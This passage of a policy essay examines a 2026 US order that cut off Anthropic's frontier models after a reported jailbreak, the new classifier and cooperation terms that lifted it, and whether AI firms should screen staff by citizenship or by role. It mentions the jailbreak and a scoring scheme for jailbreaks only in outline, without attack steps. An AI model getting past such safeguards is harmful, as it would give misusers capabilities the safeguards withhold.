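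The British government asked for an exemption, which tested the officials' reasoning. As thezvi relays, an administration official told the New York Post that an exemption for any country, even a close ally, would be "completely illogical" because frontier models must not be "running amok". Refusing an exemption makes sense if the worry was a faulty safeguard, which would be just as faulty in Britain, but less sense if the worry was Chinese or Russian military intelligence. A faulty model that was too dangerous for British users would also have been too dangerous for Americans, whom the order still allowed to use it.

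### What it took to lift the order

Officials had examined the models for two weeks before Lutnick withdrew the controls, so the terms of the withdrawal are better evidence of what worried them than their statements in the first week. Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the method in the Amazon report more than 99 per cent of the time. Anthropic says CAISI tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong", but CAISI has not published that view. If Anthropic's account is accurate, it is awkward for Kessler, who had named CAISI as the source of the government's technical judgement, though CAISI's testers may have formed this view only after the order.

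Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models and their safeguards, quick warning of serious jailbreaks and misuse, advance access to its reports on hostile users, and computing power for joint research. Lutnick wrote in his letter of 30 June that Anthropic had agreed to work with officials on protocols for Fable, Mythos and future models and to report malicious activity, according to LB.ua's *США скасували обмеження щодо доступу для іноземців до найпотужніших ШІ-моделей компанії Anthropic* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of a Reuters report. He also wrote on X that his department had worked with the company "to analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models*).

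None of the published terms concerns nationality. Anthropic did not have to check its users' citizenship, exclude any additional country or move foreign staff to other work, and Fable became available again worldwide. Lutnick had let foreign employees of Anthropic and the approved organisations use Mythos 5 while the public still had no access to Fable, which he would probably not have done if he thought foreigners were the main danger. Officials seem to have cared more about whether the safeguards worked and whether Anthropic would cooperate than about nationality.

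A defender of the order could point out that a stronger classifier also protects against foreign spies, because a military service gains less from Fable if it can't get past the safeguards. The diversion reason is therefore consistent with the way the order ended. But this also means that the risk of diversion depended largely on the jailbreak, and that Anthropic could deal with it without excluding anyone.

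Some preference for Americans remained after the order ended. By 30 June Anthropic had restored Mythos 5 only to a set of American organisations. It was still working with the government on access for its international partners, although it no longer needed a licence to serve them. Officials may therefore have had a separate worry about giving the unrestricted model to organisations abroad. If so, they have not explained it.

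Anthropic's promises are broad enough to suggest that trust mattered a great deal. New safeguards would have been enough to fix one jailbreak, but the promises also cover models Anthropic has not yet built. According to IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims*, Trump told Axios on 21 June that he no longer considered Amodei a national security threat after meeting him at the G7 summit. That meeting did not change Anthropic's workforce or customers.

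Some critics suspected that the Pentagon's quarrel with Anthropic had motivated the order. thezvi's *American Government Takes Down Claude Fable* quotes Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, who wrote on the first day that he could not tell whether the order was a legal campaign against Anthropic or extreme hawkishness. Hegseth encouraged the suspicion by posting that events were proving him right to have ended the Pentagon's dealings with Anthropic. But two weeks later the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new model, which suggests a wider worry about powerful models. OpenAI agreed, so it never became clear whether officials would have sent it an export order too.

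### What the shutdown cost

Most users had no access to either model for about 18 days. The direct loss was limited because Fable had been on sale for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. Most customers went back to what they had used the week before.

Defenders of important software lost Mythos 5 for two weeks or more, but at least some Glasswing members kept Mythos Preview, IBTimes UK reports. According to Anthropic, Preview had found more than 10,000 serious flaws between April and late May, or roughly 1,400 a week. Assuming, as a guess, that Mythos 5 would have found a tenth more, a two-week gap delayed the discovery of nearly 300 flaws. The delay would matter most for flaws that attackers found first.

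DiMolfetta (2026), in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute*, reported on 23 June that the NSA had also lost some access and linked the loss to the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic. It is therefore unclear how much of the loss the June order caused, although Anthropic had switched the model off for all customers eleven days before the report. Either way, government teams that might have used Mythos 5 to harden their systems lost it during the period when officials said those systems needed hardening.

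The order also interfered with repairs to the safeguards. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had tested Fable before its release, lost access to both models just when Anthropic needed outsiders to check its safeguards. Anthropic's foreign engineers could not work on the safeguards either. Helen Toner, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, said that keeping foreign nationals away from a company's models essentially stops its research, IBTimes UK reports. The eventual fix, a new classifier, interrupts harmless programming work more often than the old one did.

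Allied governments reacted to the lack of warning as much as to the loss of access. Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand share intelligence with the United States, but had no notice before their agencies, banks and large companies were cut off. Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, predicted that every nation would now ask what it needed for sovereignty in AI. Semafor reported that European officials were frustrated at depending on decisions in Washington. If allies respond by paying for their own models or buying from someone else, the United States will have less influence over who uses frontier AI. This may turn out to be the ban's greatest harm, but nobody can measure it yet.

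### When to trust secret evidence

The government may have had good evidence that it did not publish. For example, an intelligence agency might have intercepted a foreign military unit's messages about how to use Fable, and publishing them would have revealed the interception. Outsiders can't assess such evidence, but they can ask who has seen it and whether officials acted as though they believed it.

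In June very few people outside the government had seen the evidence. Officials at first gave Anthropic only a verbal account. Other departments did not formally review the order, and no judge ruled on it. The House members had offered to hear the evidence in private, which would have protected any source, but there is no public sign that Lutnick accepted. A secret finding deserves much more trust when people with no stake in the result have been able to see the evidence and reject the finding.

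Officials' behaviour suggests that they had no evidence of a foreign military service using the models. If they had such evidence, they would probably have told Anthropic which accounts to close, or at least asked it to preserve its logs, and Fable's return to users worldwide after a repair to one safeguard would be surprising. Officials may have shared something in private that Anthropic was bound to keep secret. But their public conduct is much more consistent with a general worry about what the models could do than with knowledge of a particular user.

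Officials who act on an alarming report within hours may not have time to prepare evidence they can share. Even thezvi, a fierce critic of the order, accepts that the White House needs the power to take a model offline for good reason and should get some deference when it claims an emergency. But lack of time was a reasonable excuse on 12 June and a much weaker one by 30 June, after two weeks of almost daily meetings with Anthropic's engineers.

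The government could have published a good deal without helping an attacker. It has to keep secret the exact jailbreak prompts, any unrepaired flaws, and how agencies identify foreign spies. But it could publish the results of a comparison between Fable and weaker models without revealing any of these, including how often testers' jailbreaks succeeded and whether Fable then did anything the other models could not. It could also say who ran the tests and when.

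Anthropic is developing a scoring system with Amazon, Microsoft and Google that would suit such a summary. A jailbreak's score would depend on how far it takes a user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker must still do and how easily others could find it. CAISI could publish its own score for the Amazon report, which would be worth more than one from Anthropic. But IBTimes UK reported that the government body that vets such models had recently been told to stop publishing its reports.

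Officials could say whether Lutnick's finding on military intelligence rested on a known attempt to get the models or only on the possibility of one. Either answer would reveal very little about sources, especially some months later. A known attempt would justify measures against a particular country or intelligence service. If there was only a possibility, the finding would apply equally to any capable model sold to the public.

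## Screening by role and conduct instead of citizenship

A government worried about what an AI company's staff might pass abroad has three main options. It can exclude foreign persons from sensitive work, as the June order did in practice at Anthropic. It can license them individually, as export law already requires for some engineers at chip makers. Or it can have companies vet everyone, including Americans, based on what their jobs give them access to.

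Companies and officials can build on existing vetting practices. Exporters have long employed foreign engineers while keeping them away from certain secrets, and the State Department and the intelligence agencies have written criteria for judging a person's foreign ties.

### How a technology control plan works

A technology control plan is a company's written rules on which staff may access controlled technology and under what checks. Exporters use these plans mainly because of the deemed-export rule. According to Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*, the Bureau of Industry and Security looks for six elements in a plan: management commitment, physical security, information security, personnel screening, training and self-evaluation.

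Suppose a company makes jet engines, and four of its 300 engineers would need a licence to see how it coats turbine blades. The company works out which files, rooms and meetings contain the coating information. It puts the files in a folder that only named staff can open, and moves the coating work behind a door that only their badges unlock. It tells all 300 engineers what not to discuss in front of the four, and checks the door and file logs every few months. The four do the rest of their jobs as usual.

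An AI company would have to change one part of this, the logging. The engine maker's secrets are in its files, so a log of who opened which file is enough. A capable model can write out controlled information that was in no file until someone asked for it. An engineer who tests whether an unreleased model will help make a nerve agent may get an answer that export law restricts, and she can't know this before she asks. Just Security therefore recommends that AI companies log what staff type into internal models and what the models produce. The company then has records to search if it suspects somebody, but its researchers have to accept that a security team can read their experiments.

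### Substantive contacts

Section 126.18 of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the State Department's rules on defence technology, contains a test of foreign ties that isn't based on citizenship. The department wrote it in 2011 for foreign companies that receive American defence technology. Until then, the rules effectively forced these companies to collect their employees' nationalities and countries of birth, which conflicted with foreign privacy, labour and human rights laws, as Akin Gump's *New ITAR Exemption for Dual and Third Country National Employees* (2011) explains.

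Under the test, a foreign company may share unclassified defence technology with an employee from a third country if its own government has given him a security clearance. Otherwise it must have him sign a non-disclosure agreement and screen him for "substantive contacts" with any country on a restricted list. The rule, eCFR's *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees*, lists examples such as regular travel to the country, continuing contact with its agents or nationals, business relationships, a home there, or a salary from there. Nationality "does not, in and of itself, prohibit access". But if an employee has substantive contacts with people from China or another of the most restricted countries, the company must presume that he might divert the technology, unless the State Department decides otherwise.

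The wording is loose. Taken literally, "continuing contact with nationals" of China would include a weekly phone call to a grandmother in Shanghai. DDTC, the State Department office in charge, told companies that the standard was discretionary and that they could refer doubtful cases to the office as a last resort. A cautious employer may decide that every Chinese employee with living relatives fails the test, which would in effect bring back screening by nationality.

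The section also doesn't apply directly to Anthropic or OpenAI, since it concerns foreign companies and their staff. An American AI company could only borrow the method, and it would need to change the list of countries too, because Saudi Arabia isn't on it.

### The guidelines for security clearances

American officials ask a fuller set of questions when they decide who may see classified information. Security Executive Agent Directive 4 (SEAD-4), which took effect in 2017, sets out 13 subjects to consider, including foreign influence, foreign preference, finances, outside activities and past handling of protected information. For each subject, the guidelines describe facts that raise a concern and facts that reduce it. For example, a brother who works for a ministry in Beijing raises a concern about foreign influence, but rare, promptly reported contact with him and a long, settled life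 in the United States reduce it. The official then weighs the whole person, and any remaining doubt counts against the applicant.

Nearly all applicants for security clearances are American citizens, so the government already has a way of judging foreign ties among Americans. The clearance guidelines also treat debt, lies on forms and undisclosed second jobs as warning signs, which a list of foreign employees would not reveal. But a private employer couldn't copy the whole process, because it covers matters such as drug use and mental health that employment law largely prevents companies from investigating. Just Security recommends adapting the guidelines only for the most sensitive jobs.

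### Tiers of access at an AI company

Just Security suggests matching the depth of vetting to the harm a person could do. At an AI company the tiers might look like this:

| What the job can reach | Who might hold it | Vetting |
|---|---|---|
| Released products and ordinary code | Sales staff, most product engineers | Legal status and government lists of restricted people |
| Unreleased models, or tests of their hacking and weapons skills | Researchers, safety testers | Review of substantive contacts |
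| Raw weights, or the power to switch off safeguards | A few infrastructure and security engineers | SEAD-4 factors, a detailed questionnaire and continuing checks |

Some foreign staff would still need licences. The export regulations let companies release certain technology to citizens of partner countries without a licence, but they have no comparable exception for Chinese citizens. The arms regulations are stricter, because the State Department's policy is to deny licences for Chinese nationals. A company can't always tell beforehand whether a model's answer will fall under the arms regulations, so it may have to keep Chinese staff out of some weapons tests, according to Just Security. Nationality would therefore still matter in a system of tiers, but only for a few tasks, not for employment or general access to models.

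Suppose the invented company with 4,000 staff and 1,000 foreign nationals has 600 people in the middle tier and 100 in the top one. It would review those 700 people, and if reviewers wrongly flagged one loyal employee in ten, about 70 would lose some access. Most of them could move to other work. By contrast, excluding every foreign national would bar about 999 loyal people. But the reviewers might miss an insider, and nobody would have looked closely at the 3,300 people in the lowest tier.

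OpenAI already had something like access tiers by July 2025. It was limiting how many employees could see sensitive work, such as new algorithms, and where they could discuss it, a practice it called "information tenting". It had also installed fingerprint scanners and blocked outside network connections unless someone approved them, according to Wilkins, in *Increasingly Paranoid OpenAI Has Installed Fingerprint Scanners and Airgapped Systems*, a summary of Financial Times reporting. Such measures, like a rule that two people must approve any copy of the weights, work even against people whom a vetting team has wrongly cleared.

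### The case for exclusion

The most developed proposal for exclusion by nationality concerns the government's laboratories. In March 2025, Republican Senators Tom Cotton and Mike Lee introduced the Guarding American Technology from Exploitation (GATE) Act, which would restrict access to the Energy Department's national laboratories by nationals of adversarial countries. In June 2026, while Anthropic's models were offline, they wrote to Energy Secretary Chris Wright, citing his department's figures for the 2025 fiscal year. IANS' *Senate Republicans Push to Restrict Chinese Access to US National Labs* (2026) reports that Chinese nationals accounted for about 1,900 short visits, 1,300 long research assignments and 2,100 jobs. Chinese nationals also used the laboratories' research facilities more than 5,000 times, in person or remotely.

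The senators called this "a systemic exposure" and, like Michael, relied on China's National Intelligence Law. Their figures measure Chinese nationals' access, not thefts, and one person may appear in several of the counts. The department already reviews foreign visitors before admitting them, so the dispute is about whether its reviews work. Cotton and Lee asked what counterintelligence assessments the department had made of groups of Chinese researchers at particular sites, and the answer would be more useful than the number of visits.

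Supporters of exclusion can reasonably argue that vetting doesn't work on some people. An American investigator can talk to an applicant's former neighbours in Ohio but not in Chengdu, where the police also control many of the records. An engineer can also pass every check honestly and come under pressure a year later, and exclusion doesn't depend on anyone noticing that pressure. But a citizenship rule would exclude a Canadian whose family no hostile state can reach, and not a naturalised American with parents in Chengdu.

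Humans First is an American group that campaigns for democratic control of AI. After Alfozan's arrest, its chair, Amy Kremer, told Fox News Digital that foreign nationals at AI companies could expose sensitive information, Mint reports. "You don't have to steal an entire AI model to get information," she said, because a spy can learn what a company is working on and who its partners are. She is right, and Alfozan's alleged recordings are a good example. But this is a reason to guard meetings and plans as well as weights, and Americans who attend those meetings could leak information too.

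A national laboratory is also in a different legal position from a private company. Federal and California law prevent OpenAI from refusing to employ people because of their nationality, according to *Hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that China could, too* (2024), a New York Times article reprinted in the Honolulu Star-Advertiser. Employers can limit a job to citizens when a law, regulation or government contract requires it, so the government would have to require companies to exclude foreign nationals. In 2023 the Justice Department sued SpaceX, alleging that it had turned away refugees and people with asylum because it wrongly thought export law required it to. The department dropped the case in 2025.

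### What exclusion would cost

The main argument against exclusion is that American AI companies depend on foreign researchers. The most cited figure is the Center for Security and Emerging Technology's estimate of about 70 per cent for 2023. Just Security adds newer figures from the Global AI Talent Tracker, produced by the think tank MacroPolo. According to the tracker, 38 per cent of researchers who published at NeurIPS 2024 and other leading AI conferences had earned their first degree in China, up from 29 per cent five years earlier.

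These figures depend on who is counted. An earlier edition of the tracker, which covered only the strongest papers from 2022, put the Chinese-educated share at 47 per cent. Just Security also writes that 72 per cent of China-educated AI researchers now work at American institutions. That is probably true only of a narrower group, since Chinese institutions supply a large share of the papers at these conferences.

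None of the figures shows how many people a ban on foreign persons would affect, because many foreign-born researchers are American citizens or permanent residents, whom it would not cover. Frontier developers haven't published how many people on work visas hold sensitive jobs. The number is surely much lower than 70 per cent of the leading researchers, but it could include people whom a project can't easily replace.

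OpenAI objected soon after the June order. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, told staff that the company had argued forcefully to the government that staying ahead in AI depends on hiring the best people from anywhere, according to The State of AI's *The AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026), which relies on The Information. The company had taken much the same position for years. In 2024 its head of security, Matt Knight, told the New York Times that it needed the best minds and that this came "with some risks" it had to work out. OpenAI has a commercial interest in recruiting freely, but Knight had little to gain by admitting to risks.

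Exclusion could also harm security, because a dismissed engineer takes what she knows with her. China recruits AI researchers through state programmes such as Qiming, and a researcher whom American companies may no longer employ has more reason to join one. In 1950 the United States revoked the security clearance of Qian Xuesen, a Chinese rocket scientist at the California Institute of Technology, on suspicion of communist sympathies. It held him for five years, then let him go to China, where he led the missile programme. One case from the 1950s isn't enough to predict what a barred AI researcher would do, but Qian was valuable to China because of his years of work in America, which no later restriction could undo.

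### The dropped proposal and the offer of help

Trump administration officials considered barring foreign employees of American AI companies from frontier models, but industry objections kept the idea out of Trump's executive order of 2 June, according to a report in The Information cited by Just Security. Nobody has published a draft, so it is unclear whether the ban would have covered permanent residents or only foreign persons.

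Three days after the order, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directed the Pentagon, the Energy Department, the director of national intelligence and the NSA to form partnerships with "willing" companies to protect the most advanced AI. These partnerships "may include" helping to vet personnel, sharing intelligence about threats and testing companies' defences. The memorandum does not mention foreign employees. On 12 June Lutnick imposed on one company much of what officials had dropped from the order. Horizon Launchpad's *Who’s doing what on AI security in the US government?* notes that neither the order nor the memorandum had mentioned export controls.

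Government help could fill a gap in companies' screening. A company can check that an applicant's degree is genuine, but it can't see whether an intelligence agency has already noticed her new business partner meeting a foreign officer. The agency could pass on a recommendation without revealing how it knew. As written, though, the offer is weak because it is optional for companies and doesn't require the agencies to include vetting. The agencies' 120-day deadline passed on 3 October, and none appears to have announced a vetting scheme.

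In October Trump announced another body, a "Super Intelligence Force" under Clayton, with Emil Michael as one of its vice chairs, and gave it 120 days to report. The U.S. Department of Justice's announcement of Alfozan's arrest quotes Clayton praising the force's creation. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the force's reported charter includes whether AI companies should be legally required to tell the government about security breaches. Such a requirement would produce some of the evidence about insiders that both sides of this argument lack.

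### California's limits on background checks

Most frontier developers have their headquarters in California, where the Investigative Consumer Reporting Agencies Act limits how employers use outside investigators. An employer who buys a background report must tell the applicant in writing what the inquiry covers, get her written permission and offer her a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a candidate should not see her own counterintelligence assessment.

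A real spy who read the investigators' report on him would learn what had given him away. But the right to a copy also protects people whose work investigators misunderstand or whom they confuse with someone else, which is a serious risk for people with common Chinese names. In 2015 federal prosecutors charged Xiaoxing Xi, an American citizen and physicist at Temple University, with sending restricted technology to China. Xi could fight the accusation because he knew what it was, and prosecutors dropped the case four months later, after other physicists explained that he had shared something different.

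Just Security proposes that the government keep the sensitive material and give the company only a recommendation, or that Congress override the state law for defined sensitive jobs. Either change would give a wrongly flagged employee less information to respond to. Trump's memorandum expressly creates no enforceable rights, so a vetting scheme would need its own appeal, perhaps to an official who has seen the intelligence but did not write the recommendation. California's duties also apply to reports from outside investigators, and a large developer can do some checks with its own staff.

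### Three cases under three policies

The cases of Linwei Ding and Abdulrahman Alfozan can show how the policies would have applied to real people. The best example of an American citizen in foreign pay is Ahmad Abouammo, who worked at Twitter and took money and a luxury watch from a Saudi official. In 2022 a jury found him guilty of spying for Saudi officials who wanted to unmask critics on the platform (Khaleej Times, *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case*, 2026). The table treats him as if he had worked at an AI company, and adds two loyal employees whom a policy might wrongly bar.

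| Person | Exclude foreign persons | License one by one | Vet by role and watch conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Chinese citizen | Stopped, unless he had a green card | Stopped only if officials refused him for his citizenship | Hired; perhaps caught earlier, after some copying |
| Alfozan, Saudi citizen with a green card | Missed | Missed | Hired; perhaps caught earlier |
| Abouammo, US citizen | Missed | Missed | Hired; perhaps caught through access logs |
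| Loyal British engineer on a work visa | Wrongly barred | Delayed at most | Cleared |
| Loyal Chinese researcher on a work visa, with parents in Chengdu | Wrongly barred | Delayed, perhaps refused | Cleared for most work, perhaps wrongly kept from weights |

Exclusion works best in Ding's case. If he was in the United States on a work visa, it would have kept him out of Google's data-centre work from the start. The Justice Department described him as a Chinese national living in California, which does not establish whether he had a green card. Licensing would have been less certain to stop him. Google would have needed a licence only if his work involved controlled technology, and officials in 2019 would have assessed his résumé before, as far as anyone has shown, he had done anything wrong. Export licences usually last four years, so officials might not have looked at him again until 2023,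 when the copying he was charged with was over or nearly over.

Vetting wouldn't have kept Ding out either, because the Chinese job offer came three weeks after his first upload. Regular questions about outside work might have turned up the offer or the company he founded, but he hid both from Google and would probably have lied. Google had a better chance of stopping him by watching what he did with its files. An alert for engineers who repeatedly paste confidential text into a notes application and export it could have caught him within weeks.

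Neither of the two rules that depend on foreign-person status would have applied to Alfozan, who had been a permanent resident since September 2020, according to CBS News. A ban on all non-citizens would have covered him, but it would also have excluded every other green card holder, most of whom federal law protects against such discrimination. Even that ban might soon have stopped applying to him, since he had a naturalisation interview on 6 November.

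Vetting by role would probably have missed him when OpenAI hired him. He was an engineer on the product team with no criminal record, which would have put him in the lowest tier, where nobody would have asked about his friends. A SEAD-4 questionnaire would have covered his contacts with the Saudi royal who, prosecutors say, urged him to join a Saudi AI project. The substantive-contacts test as written would not have counted them, because Saudi Arabia is not on its list. A reviewer who barred him for those contacts alone would have been acting on evidence that has not yet led prosecutors to charge him with spying.

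The tiers also fall short in his case because they sort people by what their jobs permit. Alfozan had no authority to enter the executive conference room, but if the allegations are true, he bugged it with a small recorder. The room had no camera at the time, according to The Times of Israel's *FBI arrests Saudi OpenAI employee accused of bugging company conference room* (2026). A lock that opened only to authorised badges would have been cheaper than vetting the whole product team.

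Citizenship rules would not screen out someone like Abouammo, and he is not a rare exception. The Maryland Coordination and Analysis Center's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025) reports that federal prosecutors charged two American citizens and two Chinese nationals in November 2025 with conspiring to export Nvidia's AI chips to China. None of the four was accused of working inside an AI developer. If companies exclude foreigners, a foreign intelligence service can recruit Americans instead. A check at hiring would also have missed Abouammo, because the Saudi payments began when he was already at Twitter. But he had to look up the accounts of Saudi critics, and a log of staff who open records without a work reason could have exposed him regardless of his citizenship.

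All three men were caught, so the test can't show how the policies would perform against a trained spy who copies little and has no visible contacts. Exclusion is most likely to stop such a spy if he is a foreigner, because it doesn't require anyone to detect him. But it also shuts out the British engineer and the Chinese researcher, and gives them no way to prove their loyalty.

The Chinese researcher would have a harder time than the Briton even under vetting. Her parents in Chengdu make her vulnerable to pressure, so a careful reviewer might keep her away from the weights although she has done nothing wrong. The company could still let her train models on a system that prevents her from copying them, and review her case again if her parents move or officials provide better information.
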